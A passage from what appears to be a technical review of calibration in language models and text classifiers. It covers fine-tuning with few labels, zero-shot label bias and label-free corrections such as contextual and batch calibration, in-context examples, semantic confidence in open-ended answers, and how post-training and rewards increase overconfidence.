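| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% | 19.5% | 16.1% | 15.2% |

In seven of the eight cases, ECE was at least 90% of the error rate, close to the maximum for an overconfident model. If these models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence was about 98% or 99% at both training sizes. ECE was higher with fewer examples mainly because the models made more mistakes.

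The selective penalty with label smoothing reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE from 20.5% to 8.9% with 580 examples, and raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.1%. Temperature scaling reduced ECE only to 15.4%, but this may understate how well it can work, because Wang and colleagues had only 80 examples to fit the temperature on this task. For Qwen2.5, they also report different accuracies before and after temperature scaling on four of five tasks. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so at least some of those figures must come from different models or test runs.

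These ECEs are much higher than the one *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* reports for a classifier trained for four passes over 564 rows. The gap doesn't show that classifiers are better calibrated than text generators, because that classifier had a different task and its ECE was measured after a temperature correction.

### Generative classifiers trained from scratch

*Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification* (Ding and Gimpel, 2019) trained small recurrent networks on six datasets as generative classifiers, which compare how probable the text is under each label. The best version also had a hidden variable that could represent differences within a category. With five AG News articles per category, its accuracy was 47.4%, 7.2 percentage points higher than an ordinary classifier's. The advantage grew to 16 points with 100 articles per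 category and almost vanished with the full training set.

Pre-training affects accuracy far more than this difference does. Llama 3.2, a text generator, was right about 87% of the time after fine-tuning on 32 AG News articles, an average of eight per category. That accuracy came mostly from pre-training. Ding and Gimpel's comparison also measures accuracy, which is weak evidence about calibration.

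Kasa and colleagues measured calibration for networks trained from scratch on 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 examples and on the full datasets. Besides the label-first generative classifier and the label-last text generator, they tested an encoder with an output layer and a network that predicts hidden words, including a hidden label. They also trained a diffusion model, which starts from hidden tokens and restores them step by step, but they couldn't compute its ECE because their version gave only yes-or-no outputs.

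On SST-5, a set of film reviews graded on a five-point scale, the encoder was well calibrated at every training size. The hidden-word network matched it only with large training sets. Among the other networks, the label-first network was the most reliable when data were scarce. Larger networks were calibrated no better than smaller ones.

The encoder's low ECE on small training sets may be a result of too little training. With 128 examples, batches of at least 32 and 30 passes, the network was trained from scratch with at most 120 updates, all at a low learning rate. It may therefore have given probabilities close to the class frequencies, which produce a low ECE without being useful. In the same low-data setting, the largest label-first and diffusion networks classified texts better than the encoder. Kasa and colleagues do not report log loss on the test data, so it is unclear which network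 gave the most useful probabilities.

A generative classifier also has a source of overconfidence that an encoder lacks. It adds up log probabilities over every token in the text, so small errors can accumulate, especially in long texts. If it wrongly assigns each token of a 25-token review a log probability 0.2 higher under "positive" than under "negative", the total difference is 5 and its confidence in "positive" is 99.3%.

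### Generative cross-entropy

Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, tried to get the benefit of a generative classifier without modelling the input. Their model is an ordinary classifier, so it is generative in neither of the two senses. Only the training loss comes from the generative formula. By Bayes' theorem, P(input | label) is proportional to P(label | input) divided by P(label). They estimate P(label) from the network's own predictions on the other examples in the batch, which gives

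$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ln \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} p(y_i \mid x_j)},$$

where B is the number of examples in the batch.

The new loss rewards a high probability only if it is high compared with the rest of the batch. Suppose a batch has one picture of a cat and two of other things, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for each of the others. The cat picture's loss is −ln(0.8/1.0), or 0.22. If these probabilities rise to 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the loss rises to −ln(0.9/1.5), or 0.51, whereas ordinary log loss would fall from 0.22 to 0.11.

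They trained image networks from scratch on 2,000 or 5,000 pictures and averaged each result over five runs. The table compares the new loss with ordinary log loss.

| Dataset and training images | Error rate, log loss | ECE, log loss | Error rate, new loss | ECE, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 16.0% | 7.8% | 14.8% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 27.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% | 10.6% |
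| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 49.7% | 15.1% | 48.3% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 68.9% | 28.3% | 67.9% | 22.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5,000 | 58.1% | 23.0% | 56.3% | 13.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 2,000 | 75.1% | 32.9% | 72.3% | 23.8% |

The new loss had the lowest ECE of six losses in five of the six settings. On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images, focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, had the lowest ECE, at 4.5%. Fewer mistakes explain only part of the new loss's improvement. On Mini-ImageNet with 5,000 images, the error rate fell by less than two percentage points, while ECE fell by almost ten.

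Zhan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under a mild condition, the loss is lowest when the probabilities are exactly right. The proof doesn't cover a small training set that the network can fit completely. In that case, the loss is still lowest only when the network predicts every training image with full confidence, so the new loss can slow the growth of the logits but not remove its cause. ECE was still between 11% and 24% with 2,000 images. They didn't apply temperature scaling because they considered the datasets too small, so it is unclear how much of the new loss's advantage would remain after this simple correction. Fine-tuning a pre-trained text model with this loss is untested.

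### An output layer or a written label on the same model

The cleanest way to compare a classifier with a text generator would be to fine-tune two copies of one pre-trained model on the same examples, one with a new output layer and the other to write the label. Several studies do this, but they compare accuracy rather than calibration. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five multiple-choice datasets. The version with the new output layer was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate for the two smallest models, and there was no significant difference above 3 billion parameters.

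Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, compared models that classify patents through an output layer with models that write the label. On a task with five categories, Llama 3.2 3B scored an F1 of 0.86 with an output layer and 0.83 when it wrote the label. Mistral 7B did better when it wrote the label, and the difference between the best model of each kind was not statistically significant. They measured calibration only for the version with an output layer. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) also trained the same open models in both ways, to recognise signs of cognitive impairment in speech.

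None of these results settles which version is better calibrated with few labels. The difference may be small when every label is a single token. *Large Decision Models* (2026) points out that reading the probabilities of option letters already amounts to using a linear output layer, made up of those letters' rows in the model's final matrix. Once nearly all the probability is on the labels, the two versions also have nearly the same training loss. The main remaining difference is that a new output layer starts with random weights, while the rows for the label tokens already carry what the model learned about those words.

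The number of weights a team trains may matter more than the choice between the two. *Large Decision Models* trained only the 26 rows for the option letters of Qwen3.5-9B, about 106,000 weights, and compared this with LoRA, which trained about 40 million. When only the rows were trained, ECE on new tasks was only 3.1% or 4.3%, depending on the training data, and temperature scaling raised it to 6.2% in both cases. But training the rows alone recovered little of the accuracy that LoRA gained, under any of 120 combinations of settings.

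## Choosing labels with no training examples, or a few in the prompt

A team with no labelled examples can give a language model a list of labels and read the probability of each. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested this on five datasets with 3 to 151 labels. Averaged over nine open post-trained models, accuracy was 72% and ECE was 0.22, close to the 0.28 that a model with the same accuracy would have if it were always 100% confident. The models' confidence was far too high, but it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (an AUROC of 0.76).

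Larger models had the same problem. Gemma 4 31B was right 80% of the time, but its label probabilities had an ECE of 0.19, close to the 0.20 it would have if it were always fully confident. The smaller Qwen 3.5 9B had an accuracy of 75% and an ECE of 0.053 when Cook and Song averaged each label's log probability over the tokens where the labels differ. Averaging brings the label probabilities closer together. If two labels each have two such tokens and their total probabilities are in a ratio of 9 to 1, averaging changes the ratio to 3 to 1 and lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.75, as a temperature of 2 would. The Qwen result was the best of several hundred combinations of model and method on the test data, so the ECE will probably be higher on a new task.

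### Why zero-shot probabilities are often poor

A model may predict some label words more often than others regardless of the text it is classifying. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, although both categories were equally common. The model tended to predict labels more often if they were more common on the web.

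A text's subject matter can also bias a model towards a label. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave GPT-J random words instead of real tweets and asked whether the text was hateful or neutral. It had no preference when the words were random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when they were drawn at random from a hate speech dataset. The two classes in that dataset were nearly balanced. A model's average probability for a class over many texts can be far from the class's real frequency.

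Post-training adds overconfidence to these biases. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports this effect regardless of the instruction-tuning dataset. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found it in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

Asking the model to check its own answer gives about the same calibration error as using label probabilities. Cook and Song showed each model the label it had chosen, asked whether that label was right, and used the probability of "True" as the confidence. The average ECE was 0.23. The error may be this high because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes.

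### A worked example of label-word bias

Suppose a team has equal numbers of film reviews that read as favourable and unfavourable. The label "positive" is on 80% of the favourable reviews and 20% of the unfavourable ones. A perfectly calibrated model would assign "positive" a probability of 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) for a favourable review and 0.20 (odds of 1 to 4) for an unfavourable one.

Now suppose the model always multiplies the odds of "positive" by six because it is biased towards that word. The odds become 24 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, or probabilities of 0.96 and 0.60. The model then labels every review positive and is right only half the time.

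A bias term adds a fixed number to one label's log probability. Subtracting ln 6, or 1.79, from the log probability of "positive" exactly undoes the multiplication by 6. A temperature can't change which label has the higher probability, so every review would still be labeled positive.

| Correction | P("positive"), favourable reviews | P("positive"), unfavourable reviews | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
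|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.756 |
| Best temperature (2.8) | 0.76 | 0.54 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.622 |
| Bias term | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.500 |

The temperature in the table minimizes log loss. An extremely high temperature would reduce the ECE to zero, but only by giving every review a probability of 50%.

### Corrections that need no labels

The team in this example would need labelled reviews to measure the bias directly. Three published methods estimate it without labels. They all divide each label's probability p_k(x) by an estimate c_k of how much the model favours that label, and then renormalise:

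$$q_k(x) = \frac{p_k(x)/c_k}{\sum_j p_j(x)/c_j}.$$

This is the same as adding a bias term of −ln c_k to each log probability. The methods differ in how they estimate c_k.

**Contextual calibration**, by Zhao and colleagues, replaces the text with one that has no content, such as "N/A":

$$c_k = p_k(\text{"N/A"}).$$

With one prompt, GPT-3 gave the text "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and a 38.2% probability of being negative. Contextual calibration corrects for this bias by dividing a review's probabilities for the two labels by these values, then rescaling them to sum to 1. This lowers a review's probability of being positive from 0.60 to 0.48, which changes its label to negative. In its experiments, "Calibrate Before Use" averaged the probabilities for "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty text. The method assumes that a text without evidence should get the same probability for every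 label, which is true only if the classes are equally common.

A supposedly empty text can carry meaning in some tasks. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of QNLI, where the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. If the question and the sentence are both "N/A", they match, which makes the model more likely to answer yes. Contextual calibration reduced the accuracy of the language model PaLM 2-S on this task from 81% to 57%.

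Contextual calibration can also fail when labels are several tokens long. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that zero-shot contextual calibration lowered the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 30.6 to 5.7 over eight datasets, most of which had labels of several tokens. On AG News, the calibrated model's F1 was 10.0, the same score as giving every article the same label when four classes are equally common. A version that also normalises for label length raised the average to 46.7.

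**Domain-context calibration**, by Fei and colleagues, uses random words from the task's own unlabelled texts. For M random texts r_1 to r_M, each about as long as a typical input,

$$c_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k(r_m).$$

They used 20 random texts. In the hate speech example, c_k is 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral", so a tweet's probability of "hate" falls from 0.90 to 0.32. This method assumes that the labels should be equally probable for a random mixture of the task's words. If most of the tweets were hateful, it would remove a partly justified preference for "hate".

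On three tweet datasets, GPT-J had an average F1 of 56.0 without examples or calibration. Domain-context calibration raised it to 65.9, while contextual calibration lowered it to 30.9. Adding labelled examples to the prompt without calibrating did not raise F1, which was 50.8 with eight examples and 53.7 with 16.

**Batch calibration**, by Zhou and colleagues, uses real unlabelled texts x_1 to x_M. As *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) sets out the method, it averages the log probabilities:

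$$\ln c_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln p_k(x_i).$$

In the film example, the average log odds of "positive" are ln 6, so the method estimates the bias exactly. After the correction, every label has the same average log probability, as if the classes were about equally common.

Batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% across 13 tasks, with one example per class in the prompt. About ten unlabelled texts were enough for good results. Because batch calibration uses ordinary inputs, it also avoids the problem with "N/A" on tasks that compare two texts.

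### When the classes are unbalanced

Batch calibration can go wrong when one class is much more common. Suppose 90% of the film reviews now read as favourable, so 74% of all reviews are positive, and the model still multiplies the odds of "positive" by six. The average log odds rise to 2.90. Batch calibration treats all 2.90 as bias, although only 1.79, the natural log of six, is bias.

| Correction | P("positive"), favourable reviews | P("positive"), unfavourable reviews | Accuracy | ECE |
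|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.60 | 74% | 0.18 |
| Batch calibration | 0.57 | 0.08 | 80% | 0.22 |
| Bias term matched to the known frequencies | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.00 |

Batch calibration makes the labels more accurate but the probabilities less well calibrated. It could also reduce accuracy if the imbalance were larger or the reviews less distinct.

Contextual calibration has a simpler form of the same weakness. If 10% of messages are harmful, a well-calibrated model should give an uninformative message a 10% probability of being harmful. Contextual calibration divides the probabilities of "harmful" and "not harmful" by 0.10 and 0.90, then rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the probability of "harmful" to 50%.

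Zhou and colleagues found that batch calibration reduced the accuracy of the larger PaLM 2-L from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC and from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP. One answer is clearly more common in both of these paraphrase datasets, so assuming that the answers are equally frequent may have contributed to the drops. Zhou and colleagues also tried multiplying the correction by a strength chosen on labelled examples. With PaLM 2-S, this raised accuracy on MRPC from 68.6% to 74.3%, but the average gain over all 13 tasks was only one point.

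A team that knows the class frequencies can use them directly. Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, multiply each corrected probability by the real class frequency f_k before renormalising:

$$q_k(x) \propto p_k(x)\,\frac{f_k}{\bar p_k},$$

where p̄_k is the label's average probability over unlabelled texts. A more exact version adjusts the bias terms until the average corrected probability of each label equals f_k, which gives the last row of the table above. They prove that it finds the same bias terms as minimising log loss on labelled texts, provided that f_k are the class frequencies in those texts and the correction has no temperature.

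In tests on GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, using known category frequencies helped on TREC, a set of questions in which 28% ask for a description and only 2% ask about an abbreviation. But on DBPedia, which has 14 similarly common categories, estimating the frequencies from fewer than 80 labelled examples made the labels less accurate than no correction at all. A team with no better information than a few labelled examples should assume equal frequencies or use its knowledge of the task.

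### Better labels are not the same as better probabilities

In this literature, "calibration" usually means removing a model's preference for certain labels to improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues state in a footnote that their goal differs from matching confidence to accuracy. Fei and colleagues report F1 and Zhou and colleagues report accuracy, so their gains don't show whether ECE or log loss improved.

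All three methods leave the scale of the log probabilities unchanged, so they can remove a bias towards the label "positive" but can't correct the excessive confidence that post-training often causes. Estienne and colleagues found that a correction with both a scale and bias terms, fitted on 600 labelled texts, did better than their method that uses no labels on every task, especially in log loss.

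A bias correction alone may do little for ECE. In a more recent test, Dhar and colleagues used one that estimated the label preference by predicting each example in the prompt from the others. They applied it to Phi-4-mini, a small post-trained model, with randomly chosen examples. The average ECE over eight tasks rose from 25.7% to 27.8% with the correction.

A team can detect bias without labelled examples if it knows roughly how often each label should appear. For example, a model that chooses "hate" for 80% of tweets when about 40% should be hateful probably needs a bias term. A model that chooses each label about as often as expected may still be overconfident, but the team needs labelled examples to find out. A bias term also can't fix every labelling error the model makes. Gundem and colleagues warn that models with many classes can make persistent errors beyond wrong class frequencies.

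### From zero to eight examples in LLaMA

Labelled examples in the prompt show the model the task and the expected answer format, but they also bias its answers. Zhao and colleagues found that reordering four film reviews in the prompt could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54% to 93%. When three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, the last review had more influence than the first three, and the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

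*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) measured how accuracy and ECE change as the number of examples grows. The results below are for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, an early base model, on SST-2 film reviews.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 0.083 |
| 1 | 93.0% | 0.163 |
| 2 | 94.0% | 0.139 |
| 3 | 96.1% | 0.126 |
| 4 | 96.4% | 0.112 |
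| 8 | 96.4% | 0.080 |

Without examples, ECE was low because confidence and accuracy were both low. When a model can't distinguish between two labels, it may give each a probability of about 50% and be right about half the time. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models were both right on 48.3% of reviews without examples, slightly worse than chance, yet their ECEs were only 0.038 and 0.051.

The first example raised accuracy by 32 points, but confidence didn't rise as much. A model that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE above its error rate, and with one example the ECE was 0.163 while the error rate was 7%. If LLaMA was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 77% with one example and 88% with eight. Growing overconfidence therefore didn't cause the rise in ECE, and lowering the model's confidence would have increased the ECE further.

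Some of the underconfidence may come from how the study measured confidence. On AG News, which has four labels, mean confidence without examples was 0.214. If the probabilities had been renormalised over the four labels, the highest would always be at least 0.25, so the study apparently used raw token probabilities. Adding one example raised mean confidence on AG News to 0.821 and lowered ECE from 0.261 to 0.043, the opposite of the change on SST-2.

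The exact shape of the SST-2 curve is also uncertain. The paper's appendix repeats the accuracies but gives different ECEs, of 0.106 with no examples, 0.339 with one and 0.287 with eight. By those figures, eight examples did not bring ECE back to its level with no examples.

Post-training considerably increased Llama 2 7B's calibration error and slightly lowered its accuracy. With eight AG News examples in the prompt, the base model had an accuracy of 86.8% and an ECE of 0.053, while the chat version had an accuracy of 84.3% and an ECE of 0.127.

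### Current models and longer prompts

Dhar and colleagues recently tested four post-trained models on tasks such as detecting toxic comments, recognising users' intents and answering medical exam questions. Accuracy usually rose with more examples, but ECE improved only slightly. On one task, deciding when to call a software tool, ECE got worse while accuracy stayed about the same.

They also fitted a temperature using only the labels in the prompt. The model predicted each example's label from the examples before it, and they chose the temperature that minimized the log loss of these predictions. The table shows average smooth ECE over eight tasks, or four for Gemini.

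| Model | Random examples | Random examples, with temperature | Similar examples | Similar examples, with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 9.1% | 18.3% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9% | 7.6% | 18.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 8.2% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10.2% | 7.3% | 8.3% | 6.6% |

Choosing the examples most similar to each new text reduced ECE for all four models, but this requires a pool of labelled texts. The gain would probably be smaller for a team with only 20 or 30 labelled texts.

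Adding more examples to the prompt brings diminishing gains in accuracy. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, most of the benefit on the two-label task came from the first 16 to 32 examples, while the task with more labels needed more examples. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) found that, with its own correction method, going from 10 to 15 examples raised average accuracy only from 72.09% to 72.20%. Neither result shows how the number of examples affects ECE.

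More examples don't necessarily overcome a misleading pattern in the prompt. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that examples with such a pattern reduced the accuracy of Pythia-1B, a small base model, to 0% even when there were 16 of them, compared with 65% in the control condition. In a prompt with eight examples, one corrective example restored accuracy to 100% if it came last and had no effect if it came first. Contextual calibration removed the problem when it was purely a preference for one label, but left a 40-point gap on a task of sorting items into categories.

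Fitting a temperature to the prompt's own examples can also worsen calibration if the model is already well calibrated. Dhar and colleagues found that it raised the ECE of Qwen 3.5 9B from 4.9% to 7.0% on a task of spotting hypothetical statements in product reviews. A single prompt has too few examples to rule this out, so a team should check the temperature on other labelled texts before using it.

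## Open-ended answers and longer text

When a model answers a question in its own words, there is no list of labels over which to renormalise its probabilities. Researchers use three definitions of calibration for such text:

- Next-token calibration concerns each token. When the model gives its most likely next token a probability of 80%, that token should come next in real text 80% of the time.
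- Semantic calibration groups sampled answers by meaning and compares the largest group's share with how often that group's answer is right.
- Entropy calibration compares how unpredictable the model's own text is with its log loss on text that people wrote.

Next-token calibration says little about whether a full sentence is right, because many of its tokens only settle the wording.

### Confidence from 20 sampled answers

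Suppose a model answers "Which river flows through Vienna?" 20 times. Fourteen answers name the Danube, four the Rhine and two the Inn. The model's answer is the Danube, with a semantic confidence of 14/20, or 0.70. If the most common exact wording, "The Danube", appears only eight times, counting identical strings would give a confidence of 0.40.

One question can't show whether 0.70 is a good estimate, so ECE compares such shares with accuracy over many questions, as it does for a classifier.

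The largest group's share tends to be too high, because the same samples are used to choose the answer and measure its share. If two answers are equally likely, the larger group averages 59% of 20 samples, or 56% of 50. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses half of the samples to choose the answer and the other half to measure its share. With 50 samples per question, this lowered ECE by only 0.006 to 0.020. The resulting estimate can be slightly too low, since the answer chosen from the first half is sometimes not the model's most likely one.

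### Why pre-training can calibrate meanings

Pre-training teaches a model to predict tokens, so it isn't obvious why the share of its answers with a given meaning should match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the earlier argument about log loss to whole meanings. The model that is 70% confident but right on only 60% of questions could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of its most likely answer by r = 0.64 and renormalising, which turns 70% into 60%. They prove that, as with classifiers, a model is perfectly calibrated on meanings exactly when no such adjustment lowers its expected loss.

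A language model has to make this adjustment one token at a time. Let g be the probability that the finished answer will belong to the favourite group, given the question and the tokens up to and including z_i. The adjusted probability of that token is

$$\tilde p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1-(1-r)\,g\bigr].$$

In the river example, the first token "Danube" makes g equal to 1, so the factor in brackets is 0.64. "Rhine" makes g equal to 0, so the factor is 1. "The" could still lead to any of the rivers, so g stays at 0.70 and the factor is 0.75. The model must therefore be able to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to answer "Danube", but it doesn't need to predict whether that answer is correct.

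The rest of the explanation is a conjecture with partial proofs. It assumes that pre-training makes any improvement the network can easily learn, and that this improvement is easy to learn when the model can predict its own answer from the question alone. It also assumes that the questions resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on, for example, TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

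### Three predictions and more than 650 tests

The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated on meanings, and that reinforcement learning, preference training and reasoning before answering can break this calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of trivia and factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct). They put five examples in each prompt and sampled 50 answers per question.

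| Model | Answers at once, in a phrase or sentence | Reasons first, on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

The result for base models is encouraging for a team with few labels, because five examples in the prompt were enough without changing any weights. But the result depends on drawing many samples at a temperature of 1.

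Model size had little effect. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Among the overconfident models, calibration error varied with accuracy only because a model's overconfidence can't exceed its error rate. However, earlier studies found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so the result may not extend beyond semantic confidence.

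Reasoning interferes because a model usually can't tell what its final answer will be until it has worked through the problem. The resulting underconfidence in base models comes from the measure, which treats the most common answer's share of attempts as the model's confidence. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts at each problem and scatters its mistakes over many wrong answers. The most common answer is then right almost every time, but its share is only 0.60, so the ECE is about 0.40. *System1-Arena* reported higher confidence after reasoning, but this doesn't conflict because it used the answer letter's probability after a single chain of reasoning.

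Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the explanation. They trained small LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to state immediately the answer that the model would eventually give on GSM8K. Where an adapter failed to match the model's own distribution of answers, calibration was also poor. This happened for all the models when they reasoned first, and for the smallest one when it answered in sentences. The test requires only questions and many samples from the model, so it can be run without knowing the correct answers, but they ran it on only one dataset and 15 combinations of model and answer style.

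### What the training objective rewards

Nakkiran and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback often worsens calibration on multiple-choice questions. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how each stage of post-training affected the calibration of LLaMA 7B. They measured the calibration of single tokens in ordinary text, entity names and multiple-choice answers. Supervised instruction tuning generally raised ECE, but subsequent reinforcement learning from preference rankings did not make calibration significantly worse.

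Nakkiran and colleagues found a different pattern in the semantic calibration of three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and one with that plus direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The studies differ in their preference methods and calibration measures. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for the reinforcement learning, which may have limited its effect, and started from a model whose calibration had already worsened during instruction tuning. The Mistral comparison covers only one family of models, but it separates the effects of instruction tuning and preference training more clearly.

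A small example shows why the objective matters. Suppose the evidence available to a model supports answer A with a probability of 60% and answer B with 40%, and the model gives answer A in a share q of its samples. If training rewards each correct answer with one point, the expected reward is

$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q,$$

which is highest when the model always answers A. Log loss is lowest when q is 0.6. More data of the same kind doesn't change either optimum, so a larger training set can't make this reward favour calibrated answers.

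In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct mathematical answers. The model became more overconfident even though it reasoned more accurately. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Adding a reward for calibration helps, but it can conflict with accuracy. A model that gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score, so a reward based only on that score doesn't encourage correct answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes this trade-off and gives conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration. Ma and colleagues instead reward the reasoning and the stated confidence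 separately. On average across five mathematics benchmarks, their method lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of training on correctness alone.

### Results for models from 2025 and 2026

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22 after post-training, and the chat format accounted for 0.03 of the increase. Within the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ECE rose at most about half as much in the larger model as in the smaller one. These figures cover the probabilities of all four options, so they aren't directly comparable with an ECE for the chosen answer alone.

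Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested five commercial models' open-ended answers on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table compares semantic confidence, using separate halves of the 50 samples, with the models' stated confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, SimpleQA | ECE, semantic | ECE, stated | Accuracy, Humanity's Last Exam | ECE, semantic | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
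| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.18 | 0.52 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 21% | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.17 | 0.38 | 15% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.35 | 0.61 | 7% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 5% | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Semantic confidence had the lower ECE in all but one of these cases, but neither method gave usable probabilities without correction. On SimpleQA, about 84% of Claude's answers to the same question agreed on average, but the most common answer was right only 48% of the time. A model that has learned something false can repeat it in every sample.

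The gap between the two methods may also be smaller than it looks, because Wang, Xiao and colleagues counted any reply without a readable confidence as 100% confident. This raises the ECE of stated confidence on questions the model usually gets wrong. Both datasets are also deliberately difficult, so overconfidence could be much lower on a company's routine questions.

Part of a model's overconfidence in its stated percentages comes from the answer being presented as its own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the model's turn to the user's before asking how likely it was to be correct, the average ECE of the stated percentages fell by 0.18. But they asked about all four options of each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost any overall drop in confidence would have lowered ECE. The benefit may be smaller when most of a model's answers are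 right.

Although base models are well calibrated, their confidence may be a poor guide to whether a post-trained model's open-ended answers are correct. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that confidence taken from Qwen3 base models performed poorly compared with agreement among the post-trained models' samples.

### How the amount of fine-tuning data matters

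Supervised fine-tuning on a team's own answers still uses log loss, so the objective favours calibrated probabilities. With few examples, however, long training can make the model overconfident, as with classifiers. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that calibration got worse with more passes over the instruction data in almost all their supervised runs. With LoRA, it worsened only slightly, often by around 0.001. Synthetic instructions harmed calibration more than human-written ones, which they attribute to the synthetic instructions being less varied. They cut the datasets to the same size for this comparison, so it doesn't show the effect of the number of examples.

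*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples of translation, question answering or mathematics, with three runs for each size. It tested 12 confidence scores, based on token probabilities or on agreement between outputs, for a total of 216 combinations.

The study measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, not calibration error. It removes the least confident outputs first and tracks the average quality of the rest. The score is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Fine-tuning can make every probability too high without changing the ranking, and this measure would not detect that.

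The size of the training set made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations when the number of passes over the data was fixed, which meant that larger sets also got more training steps. When the number of steps was fixed at 2,500 instead, size made a significant difference in 13. Much of the apparent effect of data size may therefore come from the length of training, as it did for the classifier Laya. Three runs per size are too few to rule out smaller effects in the other combinations.

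The study's main claim, that fine-tuning worsened the ranking in 112 combinations and improved it in 104, is less reliable. For BART on reading-comprehension questions, the ranking score rose by 0.626 with average token probability and fell by 0.638 with average token entropy. High entropy means low confidence, so near-opposite results would be expected if the calculation treated entropy as confidence. The other models and tasks show the same pattern. With token probability alone, fine-tuning improved the ranking in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were on mathematics.

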